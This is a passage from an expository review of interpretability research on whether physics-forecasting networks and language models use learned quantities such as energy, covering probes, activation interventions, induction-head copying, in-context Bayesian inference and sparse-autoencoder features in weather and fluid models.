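The other rows show that training without real dynamics worked at least as well as training with them, so the network probably did not learn fluid physics by predicting fluids. An analyst with only the first two rows might have concluded that it did. Modgil acknowledges that the comparison is not perfectly matched. The invented dynamics changed more slowly from frame to frame, which made prediction easier, and the single-frame network had the benefit of the altered copies.

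Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. If an energy signal appeared in Qwen3 but not in a randomised copy, the cause could be training on mechanics textbooks, or general practice with number sequences and code. The randomised copy lacks all of this training, so the comparison cannot show whether Qwen3 learned about energy from text or learned general skills and worked energy out from the prompt.

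### Overwriting the energy signal

None of these controls shows whether a network uses the information a probe can read. The most direct attempt to test this is Liao and Cao's study, in which changing a pendulum network's energy signal hardly affected its forecast. Their networks have under 100,000 parameters and predict the next state of a simple physical system. The procedure has four steps.

1. Record the activations h for many states and fit a linear probe to the energy φ. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give the energy direction u.
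2. Choose a target state s and a donor state s′. Replace the target's component along u with the donor's, leaving everything else unchanged: h_new = h(s) + u [u·h(s′) − u·h(s)].
3. Run the remaining layers for one step, and record the change Δg in a chosen readout, compared with the run without the edit.
4. Repeat for many pairs of states, and compute the correlation between Δg and the difference in energy, φ(s′) − φ(s). This is the transfer correlation, τ.

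If τ is close to 1, the readout rises and falls with the donor's energy, and if it is close to 0, the two are unrelated. As checks, Liao and Cao repeat the procedure with a random direction and with a probe trained on shuffled energies, and both should give a τ near 0. They run only one step because errors would build up over a longer forecast and obscure the direct effect of the edit.

The pendulum's state is its angle θ and angular velocity ω, and its energy is ω²/2 − g cos θ. A probe read this energy with an R² of 1.00, but τ for the predicted next state was −0.01. Liao and Cao then trained a new readout on the same activations to output the pendulum's turning point. The pendulum is momentarily still there, so its energy is −g cos θ_max, and either quantity determines the other. With this readout, τ was +0.97.

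They found the same pattern across other systems and network types. An LC circuit is an electrical circuit whose charge oscillates like a mass on a spring. Poseidon-B is a 158-million-parameter physics foundation model, pretrained on simulations of physical systems instead of text. Liao and Cao tested it on 512 simulated fluid flows without further training.

| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ, next state | τ, new readout |
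|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Pendulum, recurrent network | Energy | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.79 |
| Pendulum, transformer | Energy | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.70 |
| LC circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Particle orbiting a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Wave on a 32-point grid | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Two-body orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
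| Poseidon-B, fluid flow | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

The wave row does not belong with the others, because its 0.99 comes from a network that Liao and Cao trained to output energy. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that energy was readable with an R² of only 0.13 from the network that predicts the wave's next state. Energy is therefore mostly absent from the next-state network, rather than present and unused.

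### What a τ near zero means

These networks may well not use energy, because the states they receive are enough to predict the next one. But τ may be near zero even for a network that does use energy. Liao and Cao describe the next-state readout as the prediction projected onto one output coordinate. Suppose that coordinate is a spring's position, and that a network uses its energy signal perfectly. Quadrupling the energy should double the swing, so a predicted position of 0.6 rises by 0.6 to 1.2, and one of −0.6 falls by 0.6 to −1.2. Over a full cycle these changes cancel, so they have no correlation with the change in energy and τ is zero.

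The slope that Liao and Cao also report has the same limitation, because they fit it to the same signed changes. A better readout would calculate energy from the predicted position and velocity. The perfect energy-using network would then have a τ of 1, and a network that did not use energy would still have a τ near 0. Measuring the size of each change, regardless of its sign, would also help.

Liao and Cao found a similar difficulty in their rule for when τ differs from zero, which is that the next-state result depends on the algebraic relation between the quantity and the output. Momentum is a weighted sum of velocities, so if the network outputs velocities, overwriting momentum tends to shift the output directly. For the wave's total momentum, τ was −0.71. Energy depends on the square of velocity, and its linear relation to the output averages to zero. They write that the next-state result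 measures how far the quantity "already leaks into the output coordinates" rather than whether it is useful. On that reading, the near-zero values for energy follow largely from the choice of readout.

Poseidon-B shows a similar contrast between depths. Overwriting the total of one velocity component, a linear quantity, had little effect deep in the network (τ = +0.06) but more near the output (+0.36). Overwriting kinetic energy had little effect at either depth (+0.06 deep in the network, −0.04 near the output). Many nonlinear layers separate the deeper edit from the output, which would explain why overwriting even the linear quantity had little effect there.

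To test the rule, Liao and Cao kept the same spring system and changed the output from the next state to asinh(P), where P is the total momentum. They report that τ went from −1.02 to +0.60. A correlation cannot be below −1, so the first figure must be an error, and the paper gives −0.69 elsewhere. They argue that only the algebra of the output changed, but the task changed too, because asinh is one-to-one and a readout trained to output asinh(P) therefore has to encode the momentum itself.

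In the fluid study, Modgil avoided the problem of cancelling signs by recalculating the physical quantities from the output after each edit. One was spectral shape, which describes how the fluid's energy is divided between large and small swirls. A fitted direction predicted spectral shape with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but pushing the activations along that direction barely changed the output. None of 84 other directions in the same 21 networks had an effect that reached even a low threshold. This is better evidence than a τ near zero that a network can contain readable information without using it in that form.

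### Does the new readout show use?

The high values of τ in the last column of the table come from readouts trained to output the quantity that the edit changes, so some dependence on the energy direction is built in. For example, if the readout is linear, the best readout of energy is the probe itself, w·h + b. Overwriting the component along w with the donor's value changes the readout by w·h(s′) − w·h(s). If the probe is perfect, this change equals the energy difference, and τ is 1 whether or not the original network used energy.

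A nonlinear readout can depend on other copies of the same information, so its τ may be much lower. This may explain why the LC circuit reaches only +0.31. It may also explain a large discrepancy in the pendulum result, where the headline τ is +0.97 but a more conservative estimate in the paper's appendix is +0.17, with a 95% interval from +0.06 to +0.28. Both estimates are positive, but the size of τ depends heavily on how one measures it.

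Liao and Cao anticipate the objection that they have only described one fact in two ways. They reply that both tests use the same activations, probe and edit. Because the result still changes, they argue, it cannot be a property of the activations, so the training objective must be responsible. The first part of this argument is right, and it shows that τ is not a property of the activations alone.

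The test is best understood as a check that the edit works. It shows that overwriting one direction can pass the donor's energy to later computation, so a failed edit is unlikely to explain the null results. It does not show that the original network would have used energy under another objective, because only the new readout was trained on that objective, and the readout is what uses energy. Showing that the objective decides what a network uses would require training whole networks on different objectives and comparing how each uses energy to produce its own output.

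Liao and Cao also argue that τ predicts a model's accuracy outside the training distribution, which a probe cannot do. They took twelve models whose training data contained a misleading shortcut, a cue that gave the right answer in training but not elsewhere. Probes read the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. Across the models, the τ of the new readout minus the next-state τ correlated at 0.97 with accuracy outside the training distribution.

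The twelve models fall into two groups of six. One group had gaps of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14, and the other had gaps of about +0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Any two tight, well-separated clusters produce a correlation close to 1 or −1, so the correlation of 0.97 adds little to the observation that the groups differ. The gap did distinguish models that failed from models that generalised, which the probes could not do. It is still unknown whether the gap could rank models between these extremes, or whether it would be useful on a physical forecasting task.

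### More than one direction

Liao and Cao's main test changes a single linear direction, but a network may store the same quantity in several places. In a minimal example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off one unit doesn't change the output because the other still carries the input. Someone who tested the units separately would conclude that the network uses neither, although together they determine the output.

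Something like this seems to happen in the pendulum experiments. When Liao and Cao varied the width of a network trained to output energy, the probe's R² stayed at 0.98 from width 16 to width 64, but τ for a single direction fell from +0.70 to +0.19. They attribute the fall to redundancy. On the next-state task, they still found no effect when they overwrote 5 or 16 dimensions at once. This makes redundancy a less likely explanation there, though they again measured the effect by its slope.

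Other studies of learned simulators have needed several dimensions to edit or describe a quantity. *Compact but Moving* (2026) describes earlier experiments on a simulated world with two moving objects, which tested whether one edit could give a network a new velocity and make it continue the altered motion for 12 steps. The smallest tested edit that worked had four dimensions. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) cites work by Joseph and colleagues in which many units jointly encoded the direction of motion, with no single coordinate for it. Although it also cites successes with simpler edits, including Zhang's finding that shifts derived from probes could alter the predictions of two game-playing world models, a null result for one direction is weak evidence that a network does not use a quantity.

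Whether a network uses a signal also depends on what other information it has. In another experiment, Modgil gave a fluid network two routes to its output, a small code and a much larger description of the flow. When the larger description contained accurate information about spectral shape, changing the small code had little effect on shape. After Modgil blurred that information, a direction in the code controlled spectral shape in three of five new networks. The blurred description still carried a good deal of information about shape, with an R² of 0.61, down from 0.97. This suggests that degrading the positions and velocities that make energy redundant might lead a forecasting network to use an energy signal.

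### A recalled law can be used too

Even a completely successful intervention would not show where the network got the concept. In the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, the researcher replaces some of a model's features for "Paris" with its features for "Tokyo". If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still describes its people as speaking French. This shows that the features affect the output, but the model clearly learned where both cities are from its training text. An energy signal in Qwen3 could likewise give a τ close to 1 whether the model had recalled energy from textbooks or worked it out from the prompt.

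## Copying, recognising or inferring from the prompt

Because Song and colleagues named the mass-spring system in their revised prompt, Qwen3 could use the wording as well as the numbers. In earlier experiments, reported in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) gave the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 about a thousand successive values of a simulated system, written as three-digit numbers separated by commas, with no instructions or other wording. Song and colleagues cite this work as a hint that language models form implicit models of the laws behind their data.

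One of the systems was the logistic map, a simple model of population growth in which each value x leads to 3.9x(1 − x), with a little random noise added. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so Liu and colleagues could extract a probability distribution for the next value and compare it with the true one. The difference between the two distributions shrank roughly as a power of the number of values in the prompt. To reduce this difference, the model had to predict the spread of the next value as well as its average.

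Another system hopped at random among four states, with probabilities that the researchers also drew at random. LLaMA-2 could not have memorised those probabilities, so it must have learned them from the prompt. This only requires counting how often each state follows each of the others, and a simple program that does this had a similar error curve. The "governing principles" in the paper's title are therefore rules for what tends to come next, which a model can learn without any concept like energy.

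Liu and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the model memorised the series, because there are about 10^3000 possible series of this length and only about 10^12 tokens in the training text. The model could still have remembered the law that generates the series, since the logistic map appears in most introductions to chaos.

### Copying what happened last time

Forecasts can also improve with more context because a longer history is more likely to contain a stretch that resembles the present one. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) turned this idea into a forecasting method that needs no training. It finds the earlier stretch that most closely matches the last few readings and copies what came next.

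They compared copying with six large networks pretrained to forecast time series, on 135 chaotic systems. Given 512 readings as context, copying had the lowest forecast error and best reproduced the long-run pattern of the motion. On 23 coupled oscillators, the test system most like masses on springs, copying had a mean absolute error of 0.004. One network, Moirai, matched this, and the other five had errors between 0.070 and 0.961. With short contexts, a network called Chronos did better than copying, perhaps because it is good at continuing a local trend.

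Copying also produces the power law that Liu and colleagues found. If a system's states fill a region of d dimensions, L past states scattered over it lie about L^(−1/d) apart. As L grows, the distance to the best match shrinks at that rate, and so does the forecast error. Across the chaotic systems, the measured rates and the rates predicted from d had a rank correlation of about 0.85. A smooth improvement with context is therefore no evidence against copying. However, Zhang and Gilpin tested networks trained on time series, and they extend the argument to text-trained models by analogy.

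Springs are close to an ideal case for copying. The unit spring from the first section repeats every 2π (about 6.283) time units. Song and colleagues took a reading every 0.1 units, which would give about 62.8 readings per cycle for that spring. Copying the reading from 63 steps earlier is wrong by at most 1.7% of the amplitude. Six cycles take almost exactly 377 readings, so copying from that far back is wrong by less than 0.1%. A forecaster that could only copy would therefore fail with a history of 32 readings, which is less than one cycle, do well with 128 and be nearly perfect with 512. Song and colleagues used all three of these history lengths and also found that forecasts improved as the history grew.

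The motion of their three masses is somewhat harder to copy because it combines two frequencies and only nearly repeats. If we ignore any drift of the whole row, the spacing argument suggests that the copying error would fall roughly as 1/√L, compared with 1/L for a single spring. Copied forecasts also last longer for springs than for chaotic systems, because two nearly identical states of a spring stay close indefinitely, whereas chaotic ones soon separate.

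A system that never returns to an earlier state is a better test. In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B bare numbers from the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a mixed alloy separates into regions. The model's error for the next state fell as it was given more time steps. At first the model predicted only the punctuation confidently, then it spread its probability over many values, and from about ten steps onwards it was both confident and accurate.

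Bao, Boullé and colleagues varied the context by dividing a fixed time span into different numbers of steps, so using more steps meant less change between them. The error of a forecast that simply repeated the last state would therefore shrink at about the same rate as the model's, in proportion to one over the number of steps. However, they chose settings in which the state changed substantially between steps, and they report that simple continuation methods could not account for the model's forecasts over ten steps. They also found that forecasts for the heat equation, in a bar with insulated ends, approximately conserved total heat, but this is weaker evidence because repeating the last state would conserve heat exactly.

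### The circuit that copies

Transformers trained on ordinary text learn to copy. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that a small copying circuit underlies much of in-context learning. The circuit uses two kinds of attention head, the units within a layer that move information between positions. If a prompt contains 582 followed by 610, and 582 appears again much later, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict 610 next.

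1. At the position of 610, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding number, 582, to the residual stream.
2. At the second 582, an induction head searches for positions that carry this information, and finds 610.
3. The induction head copies 610 forward, which makes it a likely prediction.

As Barez and colleagues describe, induction heads appear abruptly during training, just when in-context learning improves sharply. In small models made only of attention layers, removing these heads impairs in-context learning. The mechanism is more complex in larger models.

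Physical data need a more flexible version of this circuit. A spring passes through each position twice per cycle, once in each direction, so the circuit has to match at least two successive readings. Qwen3 also splits numbers into single digits, which makes each match longer. Zhang and Gilpin think several induction heads could combine to match longer stretches. The match must also be approximate, because readings rarely repeat exactly. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) notes that a transformer can solve some in-context tasks this way, by finding the most similar earlier example and copying its answer.

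A transformer can also combine many earlier passages instead of copying one. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, trained very small transformers, each on a single simulated system, and tested them on a different one. The transformers used several successive readings of one variable to stand in for variables they could not observe, much as two successive positions of a spring reveal its velocity. From these combined readings, they estimated how likely the system was to move from one region of its states to another.

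When Bao, Lai and Gilpin tested the transformers on systems with more variables, the number of past readings that the forecasts effectively depended on grew in proportion to the system's true dimension. The transformers had never seen these systems, so they must have inferred this structure from the prompt. This is a case of in-context inference without any text. But the transformers inferred a table of probabilities, which can be accurate without containing a force law or a conserved quantity.

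### Recognition and learning as one sum

Copying cannot explain everything that language models do with examples. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) discusses a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Spain with Madrid, then asks about Japan. Copying an earlier answer would give Paris or Madrid. To answer Tokyo, the model must use the examples to recognise the task and then take the answer from its weights. A model that recognises a spring from the examples in its prompt similarly relies on information about springs stored in its weights.

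Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a mathematical account of this process. Documents tend to stay on one subject, so a model that predicts text well learns to infer the hidden subject from what it has read so far. Applied to physics, the hidden subject is the law, and the forecast is an average over laws:

P(next reading | context) = Σ P(next reading | law, context) × P(law | context)

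The second factor is the law's probability after the model has processed the data. It is proportional to the product of the law's prior probability, which comes from training, and the probability of the data under that law.

Suppose a textbook law has a prior probability of 0.99 and a rival law has 0.01, and each observation is three times as likely under the rival. The odds in favour of the rival start at 1 to 99 and triple with every observation.

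| Observations | Probability of the rival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.99 |

If the textbook law predicts 0.60 for the next reading and the rival predicts 0.80, the average forecast is 0.69 after four observations and 0.74 after five. The forecast hardly moves at first and then switches quickly, although every observation is equally strong evidence.

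The two laws are equally probable after ln 99 / ln 3 observations, or about 4.2. A strong prior delays this point but does not prevent it. With odds of a million to one against it, the rival would still overtake the textbook law on the thirteenth observation. Weak evidence delays the switch much more. If each observation were only 1% more likely under the rival, the switch would take about 460 observations, so it takes a very long prompt to distinguish two laws that give nearly the same forecasts.

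The context length at which the switch happens is measurable in both the output and the activations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fitted this kind of model to Llama-3.1-8B as it picked up initially unlikely patterns of answers from up to 128 examples. For settings left out of the fit, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the language model's actual probabilities. Later examples counted for less than earlier ones. If evidence grew only with the square root of the number of observations, the rival in the example above would need 18 observations, instead of five, to overtake the textbook law.

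A sharp switch doesn't show that a model inferred a new law, because recognition produces the same curve. In recognition, training has already given the law the model settles on its own share of the prior probability, whereas in inference, training has spread a little probability over a huge family of possible laws without singling that one out. A model can never settle on a law whose prior is exactly zero, so it can infer only laws that it can in some way represent.

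### When context rearranges the activations

If the meaning of a word or number can change within a prompt, the activations should show it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested this by placing unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a square grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by a random walk, in which each step moves to a neighbouring word, but never gave it the grid. As the list grew, the average activations for the words came to form a grid too, with neighbours close together, an arrangement that the words' ordinary meanings don't explain. The model also became much better at continuing the walk, and the context length at which it began to improve rapidly grew as a power of the grid's size.

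The ordinary meanings of words were harder to displace when the words already had a strong order. Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled order around a ring. The usual order still appeared in the two directions along which the model's activations varied most, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model still followed the scrambled order in its output. Similarly, an energy signal learned in training could remain prominent in a model whose forecasts already follow a different law.

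Park and colleagues suggested that the model performs the task by reorganising its activations. A 2026 reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that copying is enough. Successive words in the walk are always neighbours, so repeating whatever followed the current word last time always gives a valid step. The reply tested this by removing attention heads from the same model.

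| Heads removed | Accuracy at the end of the walk |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Removing the induction heads ruined the predictions but left the grid of activations intact, which suggests the grid was not enough to produce the right answers. Removing the previous-token heads destroyed the grid. These heads mix each word's activations with those of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. In a simulation, 16 random vectors formed a grid once each had the average of its neighbours added to it. The grid may therefore be a by-product of copying, although the reply acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the walk.

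Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation because the accuracy curve did not match that of an ideal copier, which needs to encounter each word only once or twice. A real copying circuit need not be ideal, so the head removals are better evidence.

An energy signal could be a by-product in the same way. When a previous-token head combines a spring's current reading with the one before, the result contains the velocity, which is proportional to their difference. Later layers could square the velocity without the model using energy to make a forecast.

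In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open-weight models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, could use such a grid for anything else. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two rows below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The best results were about 40% on a grid of 16 words. When the prompt included each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%. These models could therefore learn the rule, but they made poor use of a grid they had to infer from the walk.

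Models that write out their reasoning, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Lepori and colleagues tested two Gemini models with the coordinates stated, and both scored at or near 100%. Those are 2025 models and newer ones may do better, but the size of the gap shows how much a description can add to data.

### An error signal in Llama 3 70B

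Reinforcement learning offers a close parallel to the energy signal. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the temporal-difference error, a standard quantity in programs that learn from reward. Such a program keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward that each action will bring. After each action it calculates

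error = reward + γ × (best Q in the new situation) − (Q of the action taken)

where γ, just below 1, discounts later rewards slightly. A positive error means that things went better than expected, and the program raises its estimate.

Llama 3 70B played a small text game in which two successive choices of left or right led to a number of points. It learned to score well above chance over 30 rounds. Demircan and colleagues trained SAEs on its activations and found a feature whose activity correlated at 0.58 with the error calculated by a standard learning program. When they switched this feature off, Llama scored worse and its choices looked less like those of the learning program. Switching off the feature least correlated with the error did not have this effect on its choices. That control helps, but unlike Hoang and colleagues in their deletion experiment, they did not match the two features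 for how often or how strongly they were active.

In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a learning program on a five-by-five grid. It predicted better when the prompt showed the true rewards than when it showed the same moves with random rewards, so it was not just continuing the sequence of moves. Removing the rewards also made later predictions worse, while swapping their plus and minus signs had a smaller effect. Switching off four features that tracked the error reduced accuracy much more than switching off four control features.

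This is stronger evidence of use than Song and colleagues have for energy, but it doesn't settle where the method came from. The prompt for the first game began by telling Llama that it was "an optimal reinforcement learning agent". Llama's training text almost certainly included explanations of temporal-difference learning, and the phrase could have cued them. The phrase can't be the whole explanation, because Demircan and colleagues found similar error signals in the grid task and in a third task, which involved predicting words in a random walk with no rewards, and neither prompt contained it.

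Llama must have calculated the values of the errors from the prompt, because they depended on rewards that appeared only there. The procedure for calculating them could have come from textbooks, or it could have developed during pretraining because it helps to predict text, but either way Llama did not invent it while playing the game.

### Crossing the description with the data

An experiment with springs could separate these possibilities by varying the description and the data independently. The data would come either from an ordinary spring or from an altered one whose force grows as the 1.7th power of the distance. The prompt would describe the system correctly, describe it as the other spring, or call it only a series of measurements. The researchers would run all six combinations at many context lengths.

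The forecast must also require something the history does not already contain. Suppose the history records full-width swings, and then someone catches the mass at half the usual distance and releases it from rest. The prompt includes the first few readings after the release, and the model has to continue them. The earlier swings covered every distance the mass will now pass through, so they contain enough information about the force.

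An ordinary spring takes the same time per swing whatever its width. For the altered spring, the period is proportional to the width to the power −0.35, so halving the width makes the period about 27% longer. The energy also changes by different amounts: at half width it falls to 25% of its old value under the ordinary formula, and to 15% under the altered one. With a long history and a false description, the four explanations predict:

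| Explanation | Ordinary spring described as altered | Altered spring described as ordinary | Energy signal for the altered spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, cued by the description | Half-width swings, period 27% longer | Half-width swings, same period | Falls to 25% |
| Recognition of the ordinary law | Half-width swings, same period | Half-width swings, same period | Falls to 25% |
| Copying the nearest stretch | Full-width swings | Full-width swings | Stays at its old level |
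| Inference | Half-width swings, same period | Half-width swings, period 27% longer | Falls to 15% |

If the description states the altered formula, a model that follows it is not strictly recalling it, since the formula is in the prompt. The prediction is the same as for recall, because the forecast depends on the wording and not on the data. The description should be worded as a label on the data rather than an instruction, or the model may use the formula only because the prompt tells it to.

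With a neutral description, the model has only the data and its prior. If a false description only delays the switch to the right law, the number of extra readings the model needs measures how much the wording influences it. If the model never infers the altered spring's law from data alone, a correct description shows whether it can forecast with that law at all.

A circuit that copied an earlier swing and shrank it to half the width would go undetected, because it would keep the old period, just as recognition of the ordinary law would. Removing the induction heads could help distinguish copying from recognition, since it should damage copying more.

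None of the studies described so far included this experiment. Song and colleagues used a correct description and ordinary springs in their revision. Liu and colleagues gave no description, and neither did Bao, Boullé and colleagues, who list adding one as future work. Lepori and colleagues compared a stated structure with one the model had to work out, but they used grids of words and no false descriptions.

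## Networks trained on physical data and no text

Changing the prompt cannot remove what a language model has learned from text, so some researchers study networks trained without it. Liao and Cao's pendulum networks were trained this way, and a probe could recover energy from them almost perfectly. An energy signal can therefore arise without text, so a similar signal in Qwen3 could be recall but need not be.

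Training without text removes only one of the places a network could have learned a law. A network trained on the motion of thousands of springs stores what they have in common in its weights, and may then only need to fit the constants of each new spring. In that case it is recognising a law it learned earlier, from motion instead of from books. Any discovery took place during training, and how impressive it is depends on how much of the law the data and the training task supplied.

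### Which calculation does a spring network use?

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 very small transformers on the motion of springs and tried to identify the calculation they had learned. The transformers had one to five layers and between 2 and 32 activations per position. Each of the 5,000 training series listed the position and velocity of a frictionless spring at 65 equally spaced times, and the transformer had to predict the next pair. The spring's frequency, the time step and the starting state varied between series. The trained transformers could also predict the motion of springs with frequencies outside the training range.

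The paper considers three standard numerical methods. The matrix exponential is the exact one. For the unit spring from the first section, the next position and velocity are weighted sums of the current ones, and the four weights form a small matrix. With a time step h of π/6, which is a twelfth of a cycle, the weights are:

| | Weight on x | Weight on v |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | cos h = 0.866 | sin h = 0.5 |
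| Next v | −sin h = −0.5 | cos h = 0.866 |

A mass released from x = 1 with v = 0 moves to x = 0.866 and v = −0.5. Applying the same matrix again gives x = 0.5 and v = −0.866. x² + v² remains 1 at every step, so the energy stays constant even though the calculation never uses it.

The other two methods are approximations that work only when the time step h is small. A Taylor expansion adds up terms in h, h², h³ and so on. If h is half a cycle, the mass should arrive at x = −1 with v = 0, but an expansion that stops at h³ gives x = −3.93 and v = 2.03. A linear multistep method combines several past states with their rates of change. The training series had time steps of up to a full cycle, so both approximations would often have failed badly.

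Each method needs certain numbers on the way from input to output, which the paper calls intermediates. For the matrix exponential, these are the four weights. Kantamneni and colleagues proposed four criteria for deciding whether a network uses a method:

1. A probe can read the method's intermediate from the activations.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also forecast better.
3. The intermediate explains most of the variance in some of the activations.
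4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the forecast as the method predicts.

The researchers developed these criteria on a simpler task, in which transformers had to work out w from examples of y = wx. They tried to set w to 0.5 inside each of 25 networks, and the edit worked in four, partly worked in five and failed in 16. Some networks encoded the square of w, and their outputs after the edit reflected both 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same square.

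For the springs, the fourth test replaced a network's activations with ones rebuilt from the intermediate alone. The matrix exponential did best on every criterion.

| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
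| Networks that beat guessing after replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

All three intermediates depend on the same two numbers, the frequency and the time step, so a network that stores one intermediate will seem to store the others too. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this by generating artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. On the first and third criteria, the other two methods scored about as well with these activations as with the real networks, so their scores are probably by-products of the matrix exponential.

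Beating guessing is probably weak evidence that a network uses an intermediate, because 11 networks did so with intermediates they probably do not use. Guessing meant always predicting the dataset's average, which was a low bar. The size of the errors after replacement is more informative. They were about ten times smaller with the matrix exponential, which also worked best when the researchers rebuilt the activations for a different time step and checked whether the forecast changed to match.

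The tests compare only three candidates, and the paper acknowledges that the networks may also use other methods. It did not test, for example, the rule from the first section, in which the next position is 2 cos h times the current one, minus the previous one. The rule's only constant, 2 cos h, is twice one of the matrix's weights, so a network that stored cos h for this rule could pass the replacement test for the matrix exponential. Editing only the weights that contain sin h would distinguish the two methods, because the rule does not use sin h.

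The results were much weaker for springs with friction. The best probe score for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, and the share of variance explained fell to 0.16. The paper reports no intervention score for this case and advises caution about how far its finding generalises.

For frictionless springs, the evidence that the transformers use the matrix exponential is fairly strong, and they cannot have learned it from text. But the researchers generated the training data from the exact solution for a spring. Moving that solution forward by one step is the same as multiplying by the matrix exponential, so the networks recovered the calculation that had produced their data.

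### Cyclones and sea ice in a weather model

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead. It learned from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with output from a physics-based forecasting program. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of the network. They found features for tropical cyclones, bands of moist air called atmospheric rivers, the day-night cycle, and the seasons.

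The cyclone feature had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 is perfect, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. F1 is high only if a feature or neuron is active at most cyclone locations and at few others.

Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network inferred the ice from its effects on the atmosphere, but note that they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks once a year, as do temperature and daylight, so any strongly seasonal feature could match it. A better test would subtract the average seasonal cycle and check whether the features also change in years with unusually little ice.

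An SAE trained on a randomly initialised GraphCast also found daily and seasonal cycles, because the weather data contain them, but its features mostly responded to particular regions of the globe. The comparison with the trained network was qualitative and used the 20 most active features from each.

The intervention is more convincing. MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened or weakened the cyclone feature by up to 50% at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, adding the SAE's reconstruction error back in. The forecast storm strengthened or weakened accordingly and mostly kept its path. Only the largest increase produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

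They then checked whether the altered storms obeyed the laws of physics. Around a hurricane, the inward push from the pressure difference should roughly balance two outward effects, one from the air's circular motion and one from the Earth's rotation:

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = v²/r + f v

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is the wind speed around the eye, r is the distance from the eye, and f depends on latitude. For moderate edits to the feature, wind and pressure changed together and the balance held. The feature may encode a storm in which the two are already linked, or later layers may have corrected an unbalanced edit. MacMillan and Ouellette don't determine which, but in either case GraphCast has learned how wind and pressure are related.

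It could have learned this from a physics program. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the program behind ERA5 directly enforces hydrostatic balance, in which the upward push of pressure supports the weight of the air. The balance around a hurricane also follows approximately from the equations of motion that such programs solve.

It is less clear that GraphCast has a single feature for cyclones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer from different random starts and tested them on 205 cyclones. In one SAE, the best feature for cyclone position had an F1 of 0.51 and the next best had 0.20. Across all five, the best feature's F1 ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, and the gap to the next best was as small as 0.03.

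The broader pattern was more stable. In all five SAEs, several features carried information about position, and some of them also matched the shape of the storm's pressure field. In deeper layers, the best position feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later more closely than its current position. Liu, Li and colleagues found this without intervening, and it suggests that the signal moves forward with the forecast instead of just copying the input.

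### Less tidy features in a fluid model

Walrus is a physics foundation model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on simulations of 19 kinds of physical system. Fear and colleagues steered it in their 2025 paper *Physics Steering*. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Joseph, Garrido and colleagues write that work on steering a transformer trained on simulations has shown that changes in a few dimensions can correspond to recognisable physical phenomena.

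In a follow-up, *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) found less orderly results. They studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. Walrus's training data included simulations of this flow. Their SAE split the activity of one middle layer into 22,528 features, so they needed a way to choose which to examine.

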